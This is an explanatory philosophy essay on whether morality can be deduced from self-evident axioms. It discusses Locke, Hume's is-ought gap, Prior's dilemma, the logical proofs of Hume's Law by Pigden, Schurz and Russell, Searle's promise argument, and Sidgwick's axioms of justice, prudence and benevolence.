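# Can Moral Principles Be Deduced from a Self-Evident Axiom?

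## What it would mean to deduce morality from an axiom

One old account of how anyone could know that an action is right or wrong takes geometry as its model. Around 300 BC, Euclid opened his *Elements* with a short list of unproved statements, and from them he proved several hundred others. If ethics had similar starting points, a philosopher could reason step by step from something no reasonable person denies to conclusions about promises, property or the treatment of strangers. Anyone who followed the steps would have to accept the result, whatever their upbringing or religion.

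John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), thought morality could be deduced from self-evident axioms. In the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant looked for the moral law in the nature of rational willing, and in the nineteenth Henry Sidgwick looked for moral axioms that would survive careful reflection. In the twentieth century the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, the novelist Ayn Rand and the economists Murray Rothbard and Hans-Hermann Hoppe tried to derive rights from facts about living, acting or arguing.

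### Axioms, theorems and arguments

An axiom is a proposition used to derive others but not derived within the same system, such as Euclid's statement that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. A theorem is a proposition derived from axioms, such as the statement that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A derivation is the series of steps from the axioms to the theorem, each of which must be true if the earlier ones are.

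A moral derivation can be as short as three lines:

1. Every act that breaks a promise is wrong.
2. If Anna keeps the borrowed book, she breaks a promise.
3. Therefore, if Anna keeps the borrowed book, she does wrong.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Anna's argument passes. So does this one:

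1. Every act that costs its doer something is wrong.
2. If Anna returns the borrowed book, it costs her something.
3. Therefore, if Anna returns the borrowed book, she does wrong.

The two arguments have the same form, and that form makes both of them valid. Anna has to keep the book or return it, and knowing that both arguments are valid doesn't help her choose. She needs to know which of the two opening lines is true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, and most people would say that only the first argument has a chance of being sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

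An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If a proof that people have rights contains a false premise, the proof fails, but people may still have rights.

The moral content of each argument is in line 1, which contains the word "wrong", while line 2 is a matter of fact. A sceptic can ask why breaking promises is wrong, and a defender can try to derive that claim from a more general one, such as that we ought not to harm people who rely on us. The sceptic can then ask why the more general claim is true. The chain of justifications either goes on forever, goes round in a circle, or stops at a premise that needs no further support, which is what people who want to deduce morality are looking for.

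### Locke's theorems

Locke gave two examples of what a demonstrated ethics would contain. The better known is "where there is no property there is no injustice", which he thought as certain as anything in Euclid. It follows from defining property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right. If someone suffers an injustice, somebody has violated their right to something, and that right is property, so there can be no injustice without property. His other theorem is that no government allows absolute liberty, because government means a society under rules that require conformity, and absolute liberty means that everyone does as they please.

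Locke thought ethics was better suited to deductive proof than the study of nature was. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* explains, he held that our ideas of substances, such as gold or cats, are meant to copy things outside the mind but never copy them completely. The mind constructs the ideas of a triangle and of justice without copying anything, so it can know them completely. Locke thought ethics was held back partly by a lack of diagrams. A geometer can draw a figure and look at it again, while a moralist has only words, whose meanings drift. Leaving one component out of the idea of justice halfway through a proof is like setting out to prove something about a heptagon and drawing it with an angle missing. His remedy was to define each term and stick to the definition, and he left open whether algebra might one day help with the remaining difficulties.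 He also blamed ambition and party interest, which make people adopt fashionable opinions first and look for arguments afterwards.

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume used the same proposition, that there is no injustice without property, as an example of a sham demonstration, though he did not mention Locke. He argued that however exactly we define the terms in Pythagoras's theorem, we still need a train of reasoning to learn that the square on the hypotenuse equals the other two squares together. But we need only explain the words to see that there is no injustice without property, so Hume called that proposition "nothing but a more imperfect definition".

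This is too strict as a rule about where proof is possible, since definitions outside mathematics can also have consequences that take some working out. Locke's examples fall short because neither theorem establishes what anyone should do, not really because of the length of the reasoning. A person who believes that nobody has a right to any possession can accept the first theorem and conclude that there is no injustice in the world. A thief can accept it too, agree that theft is unjust, and ask why that should stop him. An anarchist can accept the theorem about government and use it as an argument for having none.

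Locke came close to this point while defending moral proofs. To show that such proofs do not depend on words, he imagined a man who gives the name "justice" to taking from others what they have honestly worked for. Everything that was true of the idea, Locke argued, remains true under the new name. But if the idea is only the idea of taking, examining it will not produce a prohibition, and if it already includes the prohibition, whoever framed the definition put it there.

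Locke meant to found morality on the idea of God, "whose workmanship we are", and the idea of ourselves as rational creatures, rather than on the theorem about property. His early lectures, the *Essays on the Law of Nature*, contain a fuller version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Locke argues that the senses show an orderly world and that such order cannot come from chance, so there must be a creator with power over us, whom we therefore owe obedience. Since human beings have natural impulses to preserve themselves and to live in society, the creator must mean them to do both. This argument does reach a conclusion about conduct, but "God made us" is a statement of fact, and "we ought to obey God" is not. Locke therefore needs a bridge premise, which is a premise that links a fact, need or desire to an "ought" and without which the derivation would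 fail. His is that creatures owe obedience to their maker, and someone could accept his whole account of the creation and still ask for a proof of that premise.

Locke never published the promised science, though his friend William Molyneux pressed him for it by letter in 1693. Patrick Connolly reads Locke's claims for moral demonstration as much weaker than scholars have usually supposed. The idea still attracted interest in the next generation. Flage (2008) counts at least twelve entries on moral demonstration in the notebooks of the Irish philosopher George Berkeley. Locke's theory also contained a tension. Forde, in *"Mixed Modes" in John Locke's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2011), points out that Locke called moral concepts "arbitrary" constructions of the mind and yet believed in an eternal law of right and wrong. If the mind builds the concept of justice as it pleases, something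 else has to guarantee that the concept matches the law.

### Where a derivation can start

Most later philosophers did not try to derive morality from definitions alone. Some, like Sidgwick, started from a moral proposition that they called self-evident. Such an axiom already contains an "ought", so the whole dispute is about whether it is self-evident.

Kant looked for a formal principle of rational willing. Such a principle is a condition that anyone who wills rationally must meet, whatever they want, much as any consistent thinker must avoid contradiction, whatever the subject. Because it mentions no particular goal, it might bind people with different goals. For the same reason, critics doubt that it can rule out much.

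Gewirth and Hoppe start from a fact about acting or arguing which, they say, nobody can deny without contradiction. Rand and Rothbard also make claims of this sort about human life. Often the contradiction is a performative one, a conflict between what a statement says and what the act of stating it shows or presupposes, as when a man says aloud "I am not speaking". The method is attractive because the sceptic supplies the premise by disagreeing. But a claim whose denial defeats itself when spoken need not be a necessary truth. "Nobody is speaking" was true for most of the Earth's history, although nobody could ever have said it truly. And so far, nothing about how a man ought to treat anyone follows from the fact that he is speaking.

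A proposition is self-evident, in the sense that matters here, when understanding it properly is enough to justify believing it. In everyday speech "self-evident" means obvious, but Matt Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, separates the two. What is obvious varies from person to person, and many obvious truths, such as that a heavy object will fall if dropped, rest on experience. It is self-evident that one man can be both father and grandfather of the same child, though most people have to think for a moment to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* connects self-evidence with a priori justification, which depends on no experience beyond what one needs to understand the proposition.

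Defining self-evidence in terms of justification is fairly recent. Older writers, including Locke, tended to say that whoever understands a self-evident proposition assents to it. By that standard, even one dissenter who understands a proposition is a problem for the claim that it is self-evident. Locke thought that even the golden rule failed this test, since a person hearing it for the first time could sensibly ask for a reason. He considered moral rules to be theorems. Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* (2016), credits the American philosopher Robert Audi with the change. On Audi's account, an adequate understanding of a self-evident truth justifies believing it, but a person may understand it and still not believe it. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that an axiom isn't self-evident, but the axiom's defenders also have less to say to someone who rejects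 it.

A complaint like Hume's against Locke applies here. Understanding is enough in the case of the father and grandfather because the meanings of the words settle the matter, but it is harder to see why it would be enough for a moral axiom with some content. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held it self-evident that one has a duty to keep one's promises, other things being equal, and this does not look true by definition. Bedke leaves open what makes understanding such a proposition sufficient. Audi suggests that the concept of a moral reason already contains, among much else, the avoidance of causing pain, so that anyone who grasps the concept and reflects can see that the agony caused by a red-hot poker is a reason not to burn someone with it. Bedke objects that this implies too many people don't understand their own words. Somebody who denies that a vixen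 is female has a faulty concept of a vixen, but it is hard to believe that somebody who rejects a contested moral principle after long thought has a faulty concept too, though they may well be wrong.

### Realists, intuitionists and subjectivists

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral axiom can be true and what would make it true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone feels, wants or believes. If realism is right, cruelty could be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

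Intuitionism is a form of moral realism which holds that we know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from non-moral ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* distinguishes it from "moral sense" theories, on which we perceive right and wrong through a kind of feeling. An intuitionist need not want a deductive system. Ross listed seven basic duties and thought each was self-evident, but he said that when two conflict, no proof shows which takes priority, and one has to use judgement. So self-evidence alone does not make a principle an axiom like Euclid's, from which other truths can be deduced.

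Subjectivism is the view that values and reasons depend on the attitudes or preferences of those who have them. People often confuse it with non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements are neither true nor false because they express an attitude or issue something like a command. The difference matters when assessing a proof. For a subjectivist, "Anna has reason to return the book" can be true if returning it serves something Anna cares about, and an argument for it can be sound. The subjectivist denies only that it would stay true whatever Anna, or anyone else, cared about. A non-cognitivist cannot call any moral argument sound in the ordinary sense, since soundness requires true premises, and so needs another explanation of why the three lines about the book fit together logically.

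Hume anticipated both positions in a few sentences. He wrote that we feel moral beauty more than we perceive it. If we reason about it and try to fix a standard, he thought, we are reasoning about something different, "the general taste of mankind", which is a fact like any other.

### Why true axioms matter more in ethics

In *Ethics and Science* (2004), Jacek Hołówka, a philosopher at Warsaw University, objects to comparing ethics with mathematics because the axioms of a deductive science "do not have to be true". Mathematicians check whether a proof is correct and see no need to debate whether the theorem is also true in some deeper sense. Hołówka thinks ethics does need that debate. If I make a promise, he writes, I should keep it because an obligation really does bind me, and consistency is only part of the reason. He admits that nobody can say what "really" means here. He also imagines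 someone who adopts the principle of utility, defines utility as the greatest satisfaction of preferences, has the parties to a dispute mark their preferences on a scale, and declares the highest-scoring option right. This orderly procedure establishes only what people think or say. He concludes that an ethics built on the deductive model would be "arbitrary and unconvincing".

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines with others that contradict it, and obtained geometries as consistent as his. They could keep proving theorems without declaring one geometry the true one. A moralist could similarly replace "everyone's suffering matters" with "only my suffering matters". The second system might be just as consistent as the first, but someone deciding whether to help a stranger has to choose between them.

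Hołówka is less convincing when he says that ethics has no method of deductive reasoning. The argument about Anna's book is a deduction, and it proves its conclusion if its premises are true. Some mathematicians would also insist that their axioms are true and not merely convenient. His challenge still stands despite both corrections, because ethics needs principles that are binding. Principles deduced from an axiom get all their authority from it, so a moral system is only as binding as its axiom.

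Hume's Law is the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. If it holds, every successful derivation of a moral principle has an "ought" among its premises. The "ought" may be explicit in the axiom, contained in a definition, as with Locke's "right", or part of a bridge premise that the author thought too obvious to write down. For any such derivation, we can ask which premise introduces the first "ought", and whether a person who rejects that premise must be making a mistake (contradicting themselves, misunderstanding the words or missing a truth) or could simply want something else.

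## Whether logic allows an "ought" to follow from an "is"

David Hume ended *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by complaining about how other moralists argue. They begin with "is" and "is not" as they prove that God exists or describe human affairs, then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". Hume thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and he wanted someone to explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". He expected that attention to this step would overturn all the common systems of morality.

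Earlier in the section, Hume had remarked that philosophers took it for granted that morality could be as certain as geometry, though nobody had advanced a single step in the proofs. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads the closing paragraph as an attempt to rule out the last way of making morality demonstrable. Moral truths could be demonstrable if they were self-evident, or if they followed from self-evident truths of some other kind, like those in Locke's proof of a creator. Hume believed he had already ruled out self-evident moral truths, partly by arguing that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so only deduction from non-moral truths remained.

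The logic Hume had learned seemed to support his point. In a syllogism, such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal", every term in the conclusion comes from a premise. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught that a conclusion follows because it contains no new matter, only the same terms rearranged. If all deduction worked like this, no "ought" could follow from premises that lacked one. But some other rules of logic allow a conclusion to contain words that are not in the premises.

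### Prior's dilemma

Arthur Prior, a New Zealand logician, defended Hume's Law in a book of 1949 and gave it up in an article of 1960, "The Autonomy of Ethics". Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, sets out Prior's best-known example:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common there, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid. An either–or statement is true if at least one half of it is true, so anyone who knows A can infer "A or B", whatever B may be. If the either–or statement about tea and New Zealanders is a moral statement, then a moral conclusion has just followed from a fact about tea. Suppose instead that it is not a moral statement. Then it can serve as a non-moral premise:

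1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common there, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, and its conclusion is plainly moral. Whichever way we classify the either–or statement, Hume's Law has a counterexample.

Nobody could use these arguments to find out what to do. A person who believes the either–or statement because the English drink tea cannot then reach the conclusion about shooting, because that argument requires the premise that the English do not drink much tea. They would need other grounds for the either–or statement, and it is hard to see what those could be apart from grounds for shooting New Zealanders. J. M. Shorter, a colleague of Prior's, complained in 1961 that Prior's examples were useless to anyone deciding on a concrete action. But Shorter had no proof that every counterexample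 would be useless in this way, and Hume's Law is a claim about every deduction.

One drastic reply is to deny that "A or B" follows from A. Beall (2011), in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*, allows "ought" statements a third value besides true and false, and any compound sentence that contains a statement with this value has it too. "Tea-drinking is common in England" can then be true while the either–or statement is not. This reply gives up one of the most basic rules of logic. Its reason for doing so is that "ought" statements are peculiar in a way that factual ones are not, which is a large part of what people hoped to learn from Hume's Law.

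### Pigden's and Schurz's repairs

Pigden keeps the rule and examines the role of the moral words in the conclusion. The fact about tea equally entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. He calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He then proves that in ordinary logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and so on), a predicate missing from the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion.

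In the proof, an argument counts as valid if its conclusion is true on every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes the premises true. Suppose "hedgehog" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises. We can change its meaning without affecting whether the premises are true, so if they are true, the conclusion must stay true whatever "hedgehog" means. Any other word of the same type could therefore replace it, and the same holds for "ought" when it appears only in the conclusion.

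Prior had noticed that the moral words in the tea example could be replaced without breaking the argument, but he thought this wasn't true of another of his examples. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. If we replace only one "ought", the argument breaks down. Pigden answers that we should replace both together, as we would with any repeated word. The argument still works if we replace "ought to be reverent" with "are hedgehogs" in both places, and nobody would think it reveals anything new about hedgehogs.

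Pigden's result depends on treating "ought" as ordinary vocabulary, like "hedgehog". Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission, treats it as a logical word with its own laws. Most systems include the law that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Since a law of logic follows from any premises, a fact about tea then entails that Anna is not both obliged to return her borrowed book and obliged to keep it, and this inference would not stay valid if we replaced the "oughts" with just any expression. Pigden replies that there are no such laws. He points out that the standard systems make every logical truth obligatory, as if people had a duty to keep tautologies true. That is odd, but a defence of Hume that requires rejecting a whole branch of logic will not persuade many logicians.

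The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz allows in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997) that "ought" may be a logical word, and he proves a different result for a wide range of deontic logics. Pigden explains in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that when a conclusion containing "ought" follows from premises without one, we can replace whatever stands under the "ought" and the conclusion will still follow. If it follows that either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common or they all ought to be pampered. So deontic logic alone never leads from facts to an "ought" that favours one action over its opposite.

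Schurz's main theorem does not cover logics with laws that link what ought to be to what is, can be or must be. He has a further result for the most plausible of these laws, that whatever ought to be is possible and that whatever is necessary ought to be. Under these laws, some inferences from "is" to "ought" are valid, but whenever the facts imply that something ought to be so, they also imply that it is so, and such an "ought" never requires anyone to change anything.

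### Russell's theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Gillian Russell asks what a sentence's truth depends on, rather than which words it contains. She uses a standard picture from deontic logic, in which there are many possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. One is actual, and at least one is ideal, meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every ideal world. A model specifies which worlds there are, what is true in each, which one is actual and which ones are ideal.

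A shift of a model is the same model with a different choice of ideal worlds. Russell calls a sentence normative if it is true in some model and false in some shift of that model, and descriptive otherwise. "Tea-drinking is common in England" depends only on the actual world, so no shift affects it. "Anna ought to return the book" is true if she returns it in every ideal world, and it becomes false if we count as ideal a world in which she keeps it. A set of premises is descriptive if, whenever all of them are true in a model, they all remain true in every shift of it.

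The theorem concerns a set of premises Γ and a conclusion φ. If Γ is descriptive and φ is normative, then φ does not follow from Γ, *unless* φ is true in every shift of every model in which Γ is true. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the "unless" clause is not met, so that some model M in which Γ is true has a shift N in which φ is false.
2. Γ is descriptive, so it is still true in N.
3. In N, then, Γ is true and φ is false, which means that φ does not follow from Γ.

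Prior's either–or statement counts as normative on this definition because, in a model where the English drink little tea, its truth depends on what happens to New Zealanders in the ideal worlds. So the argument from common tea-drinking is valid and has a descriptive premise and a normative conclusion, which means it has to fall under the "unless" clause. It does, because if tea-drinking is common, it stays common whichever worlds we choose as ideal, and that makes the whole statement true.

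The argument that ends with shooting the New Zealanders fails as a counterexample for another reason, because its premises are not all descriptive. Both premises are true in a model where the English drink little tea and someone shoots every New Zealander in every ideal world. But the either-or premise becomes false if we also count as ideal a world in which the New Zealanders are alive and well.

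"Ought implies can" is a harder test. If Anna ought to return the book, then she can return it. In 1964 George Mavrodes used the contrapositive, that if she cannot return it, say because it has burnt, then it is not the case that she ought to. The premise looks like a plain fact, and the conclusion is about obligation. Russell builds her logic so that this inference is valid, and it too falls under the "unless" clause. We choose the ideal worlds from among the possible ones, so if Anna returns the book in no possible world, she returns it in no ideal world either, and no shift can restore the obligation.

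Some people deny that "ought implies can" is a truth of logic. Pigden cites Martin Luther, who held that God foreknows everything necessarily. This seems to imply that sinners cannot avoid sinning, though they still ought not to sin. Pigden thinks this view is false but not self-contradictory. Russell does not need to settle the matter, because she only has to show that Hume's Law survives if the principle is granted.

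An earlier version of the theorem, which Russell published with Greg Restall in 2010, had no "unless" clause. It called a sentence normative only if *every* model that makes it true can be altered to make it false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out that "Every citizen ought to vote" fails this test, because in a model with no citizens it is automatically true whatever the ideals are. A theorem about normative sentences is of limited interest if it excludes this one. The newer definition counts the sentence as normative because it requires only one model in which changing the ideals turns the sentence from true to false. "There are no citizens" still entails the sentence, but the theorem allows this only because of its "unless" clause. Vranas notes that the same premise also entails that every citizen ought to murder.

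The theorem limits the exceptions to conclusions that are true, given the facts, *whatever* we count as ideal. It doesn't supply a list of forbidden arguments, because φ follows from descriptive premises exactly when the clause is met. Suppose the premises leave open whether Anna returns the book or keeps it. We can hold those premises fixed and count as ideal only a world in which she keeps it, so the premises do not entail that she ought to return it. In this sense, descriptive premises alone yield no substantive "ought", meaning one that a person could comply with or violate.

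The proof assumes that any choice of ideal worlds is allowed. A utilitarian who thinks "ought" means "would produce the most happiness" will object that the amount of happiness in each world fixes which worlds are ideal, so choosing different ones changes the meaning of "ought". Pigden points out that "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by virtue of its form, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid if we add that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. A definition might likewise take us from a fact to an "ought". Hume himself relied on one when he defined virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", which makes it an empirical question which qualities are virtues. Pigden thinks this definition is wrong, but using it does not break Hume's Law, because the definition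 is a bridge premise whose truth can be disputed.

### Searle's promise

The best-known attempt to find such a definition is by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, goes from some spoken words to an obligation in steps that come to this:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised Smith five dollars.
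3. So Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills the gaps with further premises, all of which he considers either factual or true by definition. To show that Jones's words amount to a promise, he adds that the circumstances are normal, meaning that both men are conscious and speak English, and that Jones is not joking or acting in a play. He says that promising is by definition an act of placing oneself under an obligation. The premises for the last two steps are tautologies qualified by "other things being equal", since something may release Jones from his obligation or override it.

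In the same year, James and Judith Thomson objected to the rider "other things being equal". To say that other things are equal is partly to say that Jones has no more pressing duty, which looks like a moral premise. Searle's answer was to move the rider into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" still contains an "ought", and Pigden agrees that it is a genuinely moral claim.

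R. M. Hare's objection, also from 1964, is stronger. Anyone who understands promising knows that *according to its rules* Jones ought to pay, but can still deny that anyone ought to follow those rules. Pigden's example is William Godwin, the radical philosopher, who argued in 1793 that promises create no obligations. If what I promised is just, Godwin said, I ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, my having promised is no reason to do it. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he was not confused about what the word "promise" means, as he would have to be if the obligation followed from a definition.

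Pigden adds a parallel from duelling. In 1829 the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Popery, and would not apologise. Wellington challenged him. Steps like Searle's lead from the words of the challenge to the conclusion that Winchelsea ought to fight or apologise. Hardly anyone now would accept that as a moral conclusion. It follows only that the code of duelling required him to fight or apologise. In 1969 Searle considered the general objection that, on his account, any institution could impose obligations on anyone. He replied that obligations depend on consent. By that standard Winchelsea had no obligation, since, unlike Jones, he had not consented to anything. But people have often believed they had obligations they never consented to, for instance to parents or a king, and they were not misusing the word "obligation".

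Searle distinguishes questions asked inside the institution of promising from questions about it. Asked inside, "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as "Are triangles three-sided?" Asked from outside, it is about whether to accept the institution. This distinction seems right, but it counts against his derivation, because Godwin asks the question from outside. Russell's test helps locate the gap. If "Jones has promised" already implies a real obligation, it is a normative sentence and does not follow from a description of sounds and conventions. If it reports only a move within a practice, it is descriptive, and the real obligation does not follow from it. Either way, Searle needs the bridge premise that people ought to obey the rules of promising, which most of us accept so readily that we do not notice we are using it.

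### What the barrier implies about moral truth

Many philosophers have taken Hume's Law to show that values are not facts, or that moral statements are neither true nor false. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that the law does not support this view at all. Russell proves the law as one case of a general theorem, and other cases have nothing to do with value.

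One of them concerns universal claims. Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all the Cambridge spies did. If we enlarge the model to include Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain, the universal claim becomes false while the premise remains true. Another concerns the future. Statements about the past and present do not entail substantive predictions, because we can change what happens later without changing what has happened so far. Prior's "either–or" trick works in both cases too, and so does Russell's response to it.

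Yet nobody concludes that universal claims are not factual, or that predictions about the climate merely express attitudes. We cannot deduce an "ought" from descriptive premises for essentially the same reason, so this failure cannot show that "ought" statements lack truth values. In his reply to Schurz, Pigden describes himself as an error theorist, someone who thinks that moral judgements are attempts to state facts and that the positive ones are all false. He therefore has no stake in rescuing morality, but he thinks that the case against moral truth has to rest on something other than Hume's Law.

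Hume's Law does not show that moral facts are a special kind of fact, either. Water is H₂O, though nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of the word "water". Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though no description of that property entails, by logic alone, that anything is good. The natural facts about an action might also make it impossible for the moral facts to be different. As Pigden points out, a conditional stating such a connection would not be a truth of logic, so Hume's Law is compatible with it.

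Realists and subjectivists can therefore both accept the law, and both need a premise that goes beyond the facts they start from. A realist might offer a moral axiom. A subjectivist might say that Anna has reason to return the book because she cares about its owner, but this requires the premise that caring about someone gives one reasons. Gewirth argues from what agents must accept from their own point of view when they act, rather than from an outside description of agents.

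A premise need not be arbitrary just because nobody can deduce it from the facts. No list of deaths entails that all human beings are mortal, but induction and biology give us good reason to believe it. A moral premise would need some other kind of support, unless it is self-evident.

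## Moral principles offered as self-evident: Sidgwick's axioms

Hume's Law is no obstacle to a philosopher who puts the "ought" into the axiom, but the philosopher must then show that the axiom is self-evident and that something useful follows from it. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), who taught moral philosophy at Cambridge, tried to do this with unusual care. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he compared three ways of deciding what to do: pursuing one's own happiness, following the accepted moral rules, and pursuing the happiness of everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he did much of the thinking behind the book while wondering whether he could honestly keep his college fellowship, which required him to subscribe to the doctrines of the Church of England. He resigned it in 1869.

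### Four tests for an axiom

Sidgwick knew that a false proposition can seem self-evident, so he set four conditions for a proposition to meet. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident. And equally good judges must not disagree about it.

Reflection matters because habit and strong feeling can both be mistaken for insight. In Sidgwick's example, people often see what is polite as quickly as they see what is right, and realise only after some thought that etiquette has no authority beyond the custom of polite society. Sidgwick requires agreement because, if someone denies my proposition, one of us is wrong, and I cannot be certain that it isn't me unless I have grounds for thinking the other person more likely to be mistaken. This is compatible with Audi's point that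 a person can understand a self-evident truth without believing it, because Sidgwick's condition concerns how confident anyone is entitled to be.

He then applied the tests to ordinary moral rules over ten chapters. Everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about the exact rule, such as whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed completely and the person who could release the promiser has died. They also disagree about whether gratitude should depend on the size of the benefit or the effort the giver made. A rule with enough exceptions to settle every case no longer seems self-evident. Sidgwick concluded that "I ought to keep my promises", even if true, needs further justification. The bridge premise in Searle's derivation would therefore have failed Sidgwick's tests.

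### Justice, prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick also warned against what he called "sham-axioms", which sound informative but seem certain only because they are tautologies. "We ought to give every man his own" is an example, because "his own" here means whatever he ought to have. He wanted principles that were as certain as a tautology but had some content, and he thought he had found three.

Sidgwick's axiom of justice is that if an action is right for me and wrong for someone else, we must differ in some way besides being two different people. It permits universalisation, which means extending a judgement about one person to everyone alike in the relevant respect.

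According to the axiom of prudence, we should not care less about a moment just because it comes later. We may discount a future good because it is uncertain, but otherwise we should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later.

Sidgwick deduced the axiom of benevolence from two other intuitions:

1. From the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other.
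2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, and not merely at a part of it.
3. So each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

Line 1 only compares the importance of different people's good. Line 2 introduces the "ought", and Sidgwick gives no argument for it beyond saying that it is evident to him. He thought the resulting principle, that I should not prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good, was as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes.

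### The further premise about pleasure

Sidgwick believed that John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarian of the previous generation, had needed this axiom without noticing. Mill argued that each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick objected that if a thousand people each desire their own happiness, it doesn't follow that even one of them desires the happiness of all. Mill's argument therefore gives nobody a reason to pursue the general happiness, but the axiom of benevolence does.

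To get from the axiom of benevolence to utilitarianism, Sidgwick also needs the premise that happiness, by which he means pleasure, is the only ultimate good. Without it, someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself could accept the axiom and conclude that we ought to spread knowledge, even if that meant somewhat less pleasure. Sidgwick admitted that this premise is independent of his axioms, and he argued for it in two ways. He asked readers to consider knowledge, beauty or virtue apart from any effect on anyone's consciousness, and expected them to agree that such things would then be worth nothing. He also observed that people tend to praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He conceded that this appeal to common opinion could not be "completely cogent", because some cultivated people value knowledge and art for their own sake.

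His student G. E. Moore found a mistake in the thought experiment. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore pointed out that even if a painting that nobody sees is worthless, it does not follow that all the value of looking at it lies in the pleasure. The value may belong to the painting and someone's enjoyment of it together. This seems right, and it leaves Sidgwick with only an intuition about pleasure, which many reflective people do not share.

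Sidgwick also has to answer people who accept benevolence as an axiom but think that truthfulness or justice is one too. He acknowledged that, to them, his reasoning shows only that benevolence is one axiom among several. He answered with his long examination of ordinary moral rules, which he thought had eliminated the rival axioms and shown that we already turn to the general happiness when those rules are vague or conflict. Scholars dispute how much of the case for utilitarianism rests on this fit with ordinary morality. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, contrasts John Rawls, who thought the case rested entirely on fit, with Peter Singer, who thought it rested on self-evident propositions.

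### The egoist and the point of view of the universe

Suppose Anna can spare two strangers a year of severe pain each by suffering such a year herself, and nothing will ever compensate her for it. The axiom of benevolence implies that she ought to do it. An egoist, who believes that each person ought to pursue their own greatest happiness, will say that she ought not to.

Sidgwick admitted that he knew of no proof against an egoist who says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. If the egoist also claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, Sidgwick can reply that from that point of view it matters no more than anyone else's. But Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and he did not see how to show that it should make no difference to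 a person's ultimate aims. The egoist can even accept the axiom of justice, as long as he agrees that everyone else ought to pursue their own happiness too.

Sidgwick replied that if it is fair to ask "Why should I give up my happiness for someone else's?", it is also fair to ask "Why should I give up a pleasure now for a greater one later?" If, as Hume thought, a self is only a series of connected feelings, it is unclear why I should care more about later feelings in my own series than about feelings in yours. Sidgwick did not press the point, because on the common-sense view, people need no reason to look after themselves. Even someone who took the question seriously might give up prudence without becoming more benevolent.

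Egoism troubled Sidgwick because he half agreed with it. He thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness, but he also thought he was bound to prefer the greater good of others. He called this conflict the dualism of the practical reason. The conflict would be milder if there were a moral "ought" and a separate prudential one, but the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing* that Sidgwick recognised only one basic "ought". The two principles therefore give opposite answers to a single question about what Anna should do, and by Sidgwick's own test of consistency at least one of them must be false.

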